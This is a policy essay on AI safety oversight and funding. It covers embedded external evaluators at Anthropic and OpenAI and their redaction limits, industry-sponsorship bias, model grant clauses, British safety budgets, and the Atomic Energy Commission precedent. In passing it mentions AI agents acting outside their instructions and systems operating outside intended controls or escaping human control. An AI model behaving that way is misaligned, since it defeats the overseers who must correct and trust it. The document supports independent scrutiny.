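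In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, names METR as the first team to receive such access. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR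 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that competitors wouldn't see it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

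In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned against relying on this kind of private judgement. Researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company has met a standard. Other researchers have to see the evidence before they can develop a standard. This seems right, and it also holds for applications, where the definition of a "serious mistake" is still open to dispute.

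OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, the safety research organisation Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two assessors.

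| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
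| What the company can redact | Narrow categories as announced; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

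Apollo's rule about staff could matter more than the redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo can't find the gap in the records, it can publish only that it asked a question and got no confirmation.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.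 Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家. Gyges (2026) still concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The social ties are a serious concern, but they didn't keep METR from criticising Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They still judged the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and Anthropic redacted nothing.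 The concern about withdrawal is harder to address, because no voluntary arrangement can fix it.

### Could a university group get the same access?

A university team probably could not get access to running systems by applying alone. None of the evaluators that the two companies have named is a university. A team the size of Apollo's, with six people working for four months, would need two person-years of funding. That would cost £240,000 at the staff cost assumed earlier, which is more than the largest grant from the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly ten times the entire fund. METR also had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, and a university department that held a developer's secrets would be a target too.

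There are cheaper ways to take part. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A university group could write and validate a test that an embedded evaluator runs inside the company, or lend the evaluator a researcher for a few months. Public money already supports some of this work, since METR's funders include the UK's institute.

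Most researchers studying applications need access to the organizations that use and sell them more than they need a place inside OpenAI. The records of a hospital's assistant, for example, are held by the hospital and its vendor, whereas the new arrangements cover models in training and in the AI companies' own internal use. The reasoning behind those arrangements still applies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, and this is also true in a hospital ward or benefits office. Useful access does not always require months on site. In an earlier review of a risk report, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A university could ask a hospital software vendor for all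 of these within a modest grant.

### Company money and credits

With companies' money, a public funder can support more projects than its own tight budget allows, and a company that pays may also lend engineers who know where to look. OpenAI, for example, provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. If a funder refuses such money, some good projects will go unfunded.

Evidence from other industries is a reason for caution. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Part of the gap could be innocent, because companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work. But differences in methods that the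 usual checks measure did not explain the gap, so a funder can't rely on peer reviewers to catch the problem.

Tobacco is a more extreme example. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry may have sought out people who already agreed with it rather than changed anyone's mind, but its money still changed what readers found in the journals.

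Control over publication can bias published research even when every team is honest. Suppose ten teams each test the same assistant on 300 summaries, and 4% of its summaries contain a serious mistake. By chance, some teams will find a rate above 4% and others a rate below it. If the vendor blocks every report of a rate above 4%, the rates in the published reports will average about 3.2%.

In the late 1980s Boots Pharmaceuticals paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper rivals, under a contract that barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found the drugs equivalent, and Boots blocked the paper. It was withdrawn in January 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was to print it, and appeared only in 1997. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts included a similar approval requirement. OpenAI also promised that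 payment would never depend on an assessment's results. That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't help readers if the company's approval to publish depends on those results.

Joint funding by government and industry can work when companies have no say in how the money is spent. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, drew about half its core budget from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. One committee chose the studies, and a second committee that had no part in choosing them reviewed the results. When industry groups disputed two major studies linking air pollution to early death, the institute had the data reanalysed. The reanalysis upheld the main findings in 2000, and neither the agency nor the vehicle makers could easily dismiss it because both had funded the institute.

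That model depends on companies wanting a result that others will believe, and AI developers may be starting to want this. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models, though Anthropic accepts that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its evaluations will need more outside scrutiny than those of a body with no commercial interest in AI.

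Unlike cash, a company's computing credits let it identify the accounts a team uses to test its product. The company could read the test questions and fix those answers before the team publishes. It might also give those accounts slightly better service, even if no one intends to deceive. Running some of the tests from ordinary paid accounts would reveal either problem.

### Clauses for a grant agreement

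An official could adapt the following for a grant that studies a company's product. The periods and percentages are suggestions.

1. The deployer and its vendor will provide the items in the attached schedule by a stated date. The funder will release no more than a fifth of the grant until they do.
2. The research team decides what to publish. The company has 30 days to correct errors of fact and to request redactions, and its silence counts as agreement.
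3. The company may require redaction only of personal data, legally privileged material, and trade secrets that it listed before the research began. It may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before publication. A separate disclosure period, with a fixed end, can provide for that.
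4. The team may describe every redaction, refused request and unanswered question, and explain how each affects its conclusions.
5. The funder receives the complete report in confidence. If the team and the company disagree about a redaction, an expert whom both named at the start decides within 14 days.
6. The company may approve individual researchers only on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest, and must give its reasons in writing.
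7. The company will not sue the team or close its accounts for tests within the agreed protocol. The funder will pay for legal advice if anyone threatens action.
8. If the company withdraws access early, the team keeps the data it has lawfully collected and may publish the fact of the withdrawal.
9. Researchers will declare any payments, credits, shares and job offers from AI companies over the previous three years, and the funder will publish the declarations with the results.
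10. A company that contributes to the programme pays its full contribution before the call opens. It has no seat on the selection panel, does not see the bids, and cannot veto a project or direct its money to one.
11. The team will run at least a tenth of its tests through ordinary customer accounts and report any difference in the results.

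## Safety research and the promotion of AI adoption

The clauses above protect researchers from the company whose product they study. They offer less protection against pressure from the government that funds the study, which often wants people to use the product. Britain, the United States and Singapore all fund safety research while promoting AI adoption, and all three have said that the research helps them promote it.

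### The official claim

When Britain's Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI. According to the UK government, he called public trust central to that plan and presented the grants as a way to build it. The government was more definite when it launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025, predicting in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that the research would increase public confidence, "driving up adoption and boosting growth".

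By October 2026 the same reasoning supported a much larger sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that a package of security spending will give investors confidence and help to drive adoption in businesses and public services. It also says that the economic gains from AI depend on infrastructure and services that can withstand attack. This second argument holds even if public opinion doesn't change, because a hospital whose email agent has leaked patient records will switch the agent off however much its staff trusted it before.

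The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which led to AI Forge, says that slow adoption, particularly by large, established organisations, now limits the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models or tools does. It describes healthcare as especially slow. The causes it lists include distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It proposes a "try-first" culture, supported by places where firms can test AI tools quickly if they share the results. The plan separately supports research on interpretability, control and robustness because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake.

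DARPA words the idea most carefully. For AI Forge, it "hypothesizes" that shared early-stage research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies, which presents the claim as one that could be tested and found wrong.

Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0, published in December 2023, lists a "trusted environment" among ten things the country needs in order to benefit from AI, alongside computing power, data and talent. The strategy thus treats safety work as one of several inputs to wider AI use.

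### What the claim needs

Safety research can increase AI adoption through trust only if the research makes a product safer, buyers can tell that it is safer, they trust it more as a result, and that trust leads them to adopt it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations have considered an AI assistant and decided against it. A study has an even chance of producing a repair that the vendor adopts. Three in ten of the organisations would then see credible evidence of the improvement, and half of those would trust the product more. Distrust was the deciding obstacle for one in five of them. The expected number of new users is

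1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 15

The number would be 45 if distrust had been decisive for three in five organisations, and 50 if every organisation could see the evidence but distrust was still decisive for only one in five. So a government that wants its safety research to bring in more users may gain as much from publishing the results properly as from having a public that is more worried about safety.

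Organisations that already use the assistant would get the repair too, and their gain doesn't depend on anyone's trust. The earlier case for public money rests on such gains, so it would hold even if safety research had no effect on adoption.

### Whether products get safer, and whether buyers can tell

Researchers have repeatedly found faults in applications, but they have published much less about faults that somebody then repaired. Stanford's hospital improved its drafts, but through its own development work and without a comparison group. Aichberger's team did not test its proposed defences, and Britain's grant on overseeing clinical language models has no published results. Finding faults probably leads to some repairs, since a vendor can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, but nobody has measured how often a publicly funded finding leads to a safer product.

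The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that buyers can see an improvement. Even the case studies from Singapore's testing scheme leave out the test results.

Evidence from other markets suggests that buyers respond when safety is easy to see. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used more data and found that the evidence did not support the reported fall in illness. Diners may therefore have favored restaurants with better grades without becoming any safer.

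A grade for an AI assistant would be harder to design than a hygiene grade for a restaurant. County inspectors apply the same rules to every kitchen, but a tool that summarises records can be reliable on short ones and poor on long ones. The vendor may also change the model the week after the test.

### Use without trust

The largest survey on trust, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Its findings give the official claim some support but also raise a serious problem for it.

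| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% | 66% |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% | 46% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19 | 23 | 20 |

People in emerging economies trust AI more and use it more, as the claim predicts. But in both groups of countries, the share who use AI is about 20 points higher than the share who trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. This may be sensible, because respondents were more confident that AI gives useful output than that it is safe or good for society, and somebody who wants a quick draft may care mainly about the output.

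At work the two figures are closer, with 58% of employees using AI regularly and 53% willing to trust it. Regular use here includes use only once every few months. The correlation between trusting AI at work and using it is 0.46, so differences in trust go along with about a fifth of the variation in how often people use it (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

Even that fifth may not be an effect of trust. People could come to trust AI after finding it helpful, and training could raise both trust and use. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between employees' trust in AI and their reports of good results from using it, which would fit either explanation.

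Changes over time also give little support to the claim. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, use at work rose by 2024 while average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3, with a meaningful fall in ten of them. The share of employees who trusted AI at work dropped from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience of errors had given people a healthier view of what the tools can do. Free and convenient chatbots arrived during those two years, so trust could still have affected use but been outweighed by their arrival. But a government that wants wider use evidently doesn't have to wait for trust to rise.

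KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped fund the survey, and the university team says it worked independently. The survey relies on self-reports collected before AI agents became common.

In the survey, people who thought their country's AI laws were adequate also trusted AI much more (a correlation of 0.67) and used it somewhat more (0.45). The same doubts about cause and effect apply. Even so, a minister whose real aim is public trust might do better with one well-enforced rule than with many research grants, because few members of the public will hear of the grants.

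Experiments can establish which way the causation runs, and the best-known ones suggest that safety research could reduce use. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical forecasting model and a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. These models were much simpler than a chatbot, but a study that publicises an assistant's error rate also shows users that it makes mistakes, and a fix may come months later, if at all.

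A fall in use is sometimes the right result. Two-thirds of employees told Gillespie's team that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said that AI had led them to make mistakes. In the survey of clinicians described earlier, those who trusted their drafting tools more also checked less. Research does harm if it persuades people to trust a tool that invents diagnoses. The sensible aim is trust that matches the product's reliability, and a funder can't judge whether a study has achieved this from the number of new users.

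### What holds firms back

Firms that don't use AI seldom give safety as the main reason. In 2023, the Office for National Statistics asked British firms what made AI hard to adopt. The most common answer was difficulty finding a use for it (39%), followed by cost (21%) and lack of expertise (16%). In the United States, Census Bureau researchers reported in 2024 that most firms with no plans for AI thought it didn't apply to them, based on a survey that samples about 1.2 million businesses. Both surveys are old for this field, and better products have since made uses easier to find.

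More recent government documents give similar reasons. The UK government's *AI Champions Adoption Plans summaries* put the share of firms using at least one AI technology at 25%, and at 39% in the digital and technology sector, where integrating AI into work is now a bigger difficulty than adopting it. Its *AI adoption plan advanced manufacturing* identifies the lack of a national route linking innovation, workforce skills and deployment as the barrier, and says this is "not a technology issue". In Canada, *The SME AI adoption blueprint* from ISED, the federal industry department, lists small firms' gaps in infrastructure, talent and capital, along with uncertainty about regulation and governance. *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, part of the AI strategy from MBIE, the country's business ministry, names poor understanding and low perceived value as a frequently cited barrier.

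Safety research can help with one item on these lists, uncertainty about governance. A hospital manager who doesn't know what level of error a regulator would accept may put off buying anything, and a validated test would give both of them a number to discuss. Some firms that distrust AI may also give other reasons for not using it. A firm that tried a tool, found it unreliable and gave up might report that it had no use for AI. The surveys therefore probably understate the importance of safety, though they would have to understate it badly for safety to matter as much as cost and the lack of a use.

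A government that mainly wants AI adoption has more direct ways to promote it than funding safety research. For example, Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes a British government fund opened in June 2026 to train businesses and help them adopt AI.

Another weakness of the adoption argument is that it can justify almost any amount of safety spending. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports the Treasury's figure, taken from the OECD, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, the lower figure is worth about £12 billion in the first year, or £33 million a day. The £4 million spent on the systemic grants would pay for itself if it brought those gains forward by three hours. No survey could detect an effect that small, so nobody could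 show that the grants had failed to produce it. An official also couldn't use the argument to choose between two proposals, because both would pass.

### The October 2026 package

The new Chancellor, John Healey, announced the package four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists the items for domestic firms and local adoption alongside the four for security.

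| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute (additional money) | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| **Four security items** | **415** |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies (additional money) | 60 |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 |
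| **Domestic firms and skills** | **138** |
| **Local AI partnerships** | **30** |
| **Total of these lines** | **583** |

There is also £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. The Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services, which brings the total to £647 million before the jobs money. The headline figures were higher. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the original package above £600 million, and Koopman puts the final one above £700 million, so both presumably include further items or several years of the jobs money. The package also attracted up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical help for the biosecurity lab from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shouldn't count as public spending because it comes from companies.

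On these figures, 71% of the £583 million goes to security, 24% to domestic firms and 5% to local partnerships. Much of the security money pays for using AI rather than for studying whether AI is safe, so the split overstates the priority the government gives to safety over promotion. The £100 million biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and the vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses. These three total £230 million, or 55% of the security money. Another £65 million goes to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

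Of the four items, only the AI Security Institute's £120 million, about a fifth of the £583 million, is mainly for understanding AI systems and their risks. According to HM Treasury, the institute will spend it on testing and research, including testing new systems and developing technical standards. Some of the money could go to work on deployed applications, but the institute's recent priorities suggest a focus on the developers of the most advanced models.

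The unit added on Budget day deals more directly with deployed products. Koopman describes its task as detecting AI systems that operate outside their intended controls and responding to incidents, at a time when businesses and public services are deploying more agents. The unit is an operational body and does not fund research, but its incident records could be very useful to researchers if the government gave them access.

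The first phase of systemic safety grants, which did support research on deployed systems, cost £4 million, far less than any of these budget lines.

| October 2026 line | The £4 million as a share of it |
|---|---|
| Four security items together (£415m) | 1.0% |
| AI Security Institute (£120m) | 3.3% |
| National Cyber Shield (£60m) | 6.7% |
| Local AI partnerships (£30m) | 13.3% |

The comparison is unfair in two ways. The grants paid for a year of research beginning in February 2025, while the later money may cover several years. If the institute spent its £120 million evenly over four years, the grants would equal 13% of the annual £30 million. The purposes also differ, because a vulnerability centre needs equipment and permanent staff, whereas a university team needs salaries and access. Although the sums don't show that one budget is too small or the other too large, they do show that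 a government can spend hundreds of millions of pounds on "AI security" without funding a single study of how social workers check an AI summary. Only a breakdown of a headline total would show whether it includes such a study.

The proportions are similar in the United States. According to NSF's AI page, *Super Intelligence*, the foundation invests over $700 million a year in AI and aims to move the results into American businesses. Its 2023 safety call had about $10 million a year, or 1.4% of that. Other NSF programmes also fund some safety work, so safety's total share is higher.

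### One government as promoter, buyer and funder

The AI Security Institute ran the Challenge Fund on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the fund's government grant listing (AI Security Institute, 2025). The department's ministers were then promoting AI across the economy. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* urged them to "push hard" on adoption and to have the public sector rapidly pilot and scale up AI products.

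The state has since become a more active customer. Under HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), it pays young British companies to develop AI for public services. The ministers who chose the companies will want the products to work. If a study finds serious mistakes in 4% of one product's summaries, the finding will embarrass the company, the service that uses the product and the people who announced the competition.

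The conflict matters even if nobody suppresses the study, because an official can hold the report back until after the rollout or decline to fund the obvious follow-up. Project selection is even easier to bias. If reviewers score bids partly on how much they will raise public confidence, a team that expects to find faults starts at a disadvantage to one that proposes to study why patients are nervous. Funding then shifts from research on whether a product deserves trust to research on how to make people trust it. A safety budget shouldn't pay for marketing, though research on trust has other uses, such as designing clear warnings.

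Political direction of this sort does happen. In its 2025 plan the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI risk framework. Politicians thus changed the list of harms that a technical body may name, which some people welcomed and others deplored. NIST also never published the findings of its October 2024 red-teaming exercise. Neither case involves Britain or shows that a ministry hid faults in a product it had bought.

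In a speech in October 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, looked forward to machines that would help British businesses become more productive and called public safety his non-negotiable priority. He cited a precedent from 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. It is a good precedent for building expertise inside the state, but it is less helpful on conflicts of interest because the inspectors answered to the Home Office, which was not also promoting the construction of mills.

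### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power is a closer parallel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. The AEC also paid for most of the safety research, largely in government laboratories.

A dispute over emergency cooling strained the arrangement. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a back-up system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In tests on a small model in Idaho around the end of 1970, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. The model was crude, so this didn't prove that a full-sized system would fail. But the AEC had been licensing reactors based on calculations that hadn't predicted this result. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's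 own laboratories said they doubted those calculations. Some complained that the division in charge of safety research cared more about its main project, a new type of reactor, and had underfunded their work. In the mid-1960s, the AEC had also prepared an alarming update of its study of major accidents, which it didn't publish until 1973.

In 1973 the chair of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of the division that developed reactors and into a division of its own. Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The Act also gave the new regulator its own research office, so it didn't have to rely on the developers' findings.

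That last provision is the most instructive for a funder, because a separate regulator that had to rely on the promoting agency for all its evidence would have been independent in name only. The separation was still incomplete, because the development agency kept the large test facilities and the regulator had to pay to use them. A university team that needs a ministry's permission to study the ministry's chatbot has a similar problem.

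After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the regulator, despite the division. Other critics argue that the regulator became too cautious because it was blamed for accidents but got no credit for electricity. Congress partly agreed in 2024, when it told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. This history is weak evidence on whether independent safety research helps adoption, because orders for American reactors collapsed in the 1970s for several reasons, including high costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

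The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. The US Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence, while the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power even to demand access to a model, so its findings are a less direct threat to those promoting AI. Reactors were also few, expensive and slow to change. Congress took years to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. A similar delay would be too long for many language-model products, though the resulting institutions could still deal with later ones.

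### The case for keeping the functions together

The strongest reason not to split safety research and AI promotion between two bodies, as the United States split the Atomic Energy Commission, is that experts are scarce. The British government has perhaps a hundred people who can test an advanced AI system properly, and if they were divided between two institutes, both might do the work badly. Companies may also share more with a body that can help them reach customers than with one that can only find fault.

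A safety team inside the buying department hears about a product before the contract is signed, when changes are easy to make. An outside team often hears about it after the launch and publishes its findings a year later. The department promoting adoption also has a reason to want accurate findings, since a scandal over one council's assistant could set back the use of assistants in every other council. But this incentive is weak in the short run, because the minister who announces a rollout has often moved on before its faults are discovered.

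Someone also has to weigh safety against the harm of delay. If an assistant saves nurses an hour a shift, a safety body that considers only the assistant's errors may block it even if it does more good than harm. A minister responsible for both safety and adoption can weigh the errors against the time saved.

Singapore's arrangement has both advantages and drawbacks. IMDA, which launched the testing scheme, both develops and regulates the country's technology and media industries. Its ties to industry must have helped it match deployers with testers so quickly. But keeping the results private also suits the companies that IMDA is responsible for developing.

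On balance, there is a good case for having the same specialists advise buyers and run tests. It is much harder to defend letting the minister who promotes a product decide which studies of it to fund and when to publish them.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate budget | Moving safety money to a rollout that is short of cash | Choosing harmless projects; cutting the budget next time |
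| A duty to publish | Burying or delaying a bad result | Never commissioning the awkward study |
| Outside control of selection | Favouring bids that promise good news | Narrowing the theme of the call beforehand |
| A rule that findings can halt a rollout | Ignoring a published result | Setting the threshold so high that nothing reaches it |

A separate budget works best when a formula sets it. One model is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. Its American health funder set aside 3% of its budget, and later 5%, for research on the ethical, legal and social effects. The same shares of the £168 million that the October 2026 package gives to domestic firms and local partnerships would be £5.0 million and £8.4 million. The second figure happens to be almost exactly what Britain originally promised for systemic safety grants. A formula makes funding for safety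 research grow with the campaign the research is meant to examine, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Critics of the genome programme complained that its research on these effects had little influence on policy.

A duty to publish is the cheapest remedy and needs no new organisation. The grant agreement could require the team to release its report within 90 days of finishing it, with extra time only to fix a security flaw, and could bar the department from requesting changes except to correct errors of fact. The British state already binds itself in this way with official statistics. Statisticians announce release dates in advance, and since 2017 the Office for National Statistics has not shown ministers its figures early. Growth figures come out on the announced morning even though they often embarrass the government. The duty should cover both grants and tests that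 a department commissions from private firms, or officials will commission the sensitive studies from firms instead.

Britain already has most of what it needs for outside selection of projects. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 includes the Haldane principle, under which experts rather than ministers judge individual research proposals to the research councils. But the AI Security Institute kept the final choice for the systemic grants. Since ministers answer to Parliament for the money, a department could still set the theme and leave the choice of projects to a research council. The panel would need both academics and people who have run services, because academics may prefer an elegant study to a useful one.

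The halting rule is the most powerful of the four and the hardest to write. It suits products that the state buys, because the contract can include it. Suppose that a health service accepts serious mistakes in 2% of an assistant's summaries, and that clinicians review 500 summaries from across the service each month. At that rate, they would expect to find ten serious mistakes. The rule has to specify how many mistakes would trigger a halt.

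| Halt the rollout at | Chance of a needless halt within a year, if the rate stays at 2% | Chance of a halt in any one month, if the rate doubles to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mistakes | 44% | 85% |
| 20 mistakes | 4% | 53% |

A threshold of 16 would stop a sound product by chance in nearly half of all years, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule. A threshold of 20 rarely causes needless halts, but a product that has become twice as dangerous has almost an even chance of getting through the first month. The chance of catching it rises to 78% over two months. A larger sample would improve both columns but take more of clinicians' time.

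If "halt" means withdrawing the assistant from every ward at once, nobody will want to invoke the rule, and patients may suffer from the sudden change. A better first step is to stop adding new sites and require a second check at existing ones until an independent reviewer has looked at the cause. The minister could overrule the reviewer but would have to publish the reasons. The department should also set the threshold before the rollout starts, when it doesn't yet know which figure would be convenient.

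A department with little time should begin with the duty to publish, because the other remedies are hard to enforce if nobody outside can see the results. Outside selection of studies should come next, because publishing achieves little if the department commissions only harmless studies. The separate budget matters most for programmes that must outlast a change of minister. The halting rule is justified where a product can injure people, as a clinical assistant can, but is excessive for a tool that drafts replies about bin collections.

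## Judging whether the funding worked

A duty to publish makes findings available to hospitals, regulators and companies. The funder still has to find out whether any of them did something differently as a result, and whether they would have done it without the grant. Both questions are much easier to answer if somebody starts collecting evidence before the projects begin.

### What the programme promised

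None of the statements of purpose for Britain's Systemic Safety Grants set a numerical target for results. In May 2024 the UK government said that the most promising proposals would grow into longer-term projects and could receive further funding. That October the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* set three goals for the first phase: an initial understanding of the risks of deploying the most advanced AI in key sectors, a wider research community, and promising mitigations that the institute could promote in later phases.

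By the time the 20 projects were running, the wording of the objectives had changed. The AI Security Institute's grants page listed them as understanding systemic risks, developing "robust safety frameworks" and encouraging collaboration between disciplines. They no longer included mitigations to promote later. Such changes are common and probably innocent, but an evaluator who works from the latest description will nearly always find that a programme met its aims.

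A promise is useful to an evaluator only if it is possible to show that it was not kept. For the grant on overseeing language models in clinics, the promise might be that by February 2027, two hospitals outside the research team will have changed how staff check AI-drafted summaries, and that each will state in writing that the project was a reason. The funder should also record how those hospitals check summaries at the start, because people's memories of this will be unreliable two years later.

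### Why a count of papers misleads

Papers that acknowledge the programme are the easiest output to count, but they can include research done mostly before the funding began. Aichberger and colleagues' paper on an attack against computer-using agents names the grant in its acknowledgements, but the team first posted it in March 2025. The grants had begun on 5 February, and the AI Security Institute announced the winners on 3 April. The money could have paid for at most eight weeks of work before the paper appeared, so most of the research almost certainly came first. The grant may have supported later revisions, and it may be paying for the certification work that the project also promised, but neither would make the original result an effect of the grant.

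Publication totals can also include the same study more than once. The Southampton project on working out where a photograph was taken produced *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025). Its acknowledgements list one grant from the institute and its research-council partner, and another from Responsible AI UK, a separate public programme. The study exists as both a preprint and a paper in a symposium's proceedings. If both programmes count both records, one study is counted as four publications.

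The Alan Turing Institute's project on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents has generated even more activity. Its main report is *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Stockwell, Janjeva and McDonald, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. Stockwell also submitted evidence to Meta's Oversight Board and wrote on the subject for the security magazine Intersec (2026). Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* covered a discussion of the work at a British Embassy round table in Warsaw. This activity helps people hear about the findings, but in a spreadsheet of "engagements" it would count as four or five successes for one piece of research, before anyone had acted on it.

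University publicity is even weaker evidence. The announcement of the 20 winners was a list of grants, and Oxford's contribution was winning some of them. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* described the announcement as "a new national strategy" to which Oxford had made key contributions.

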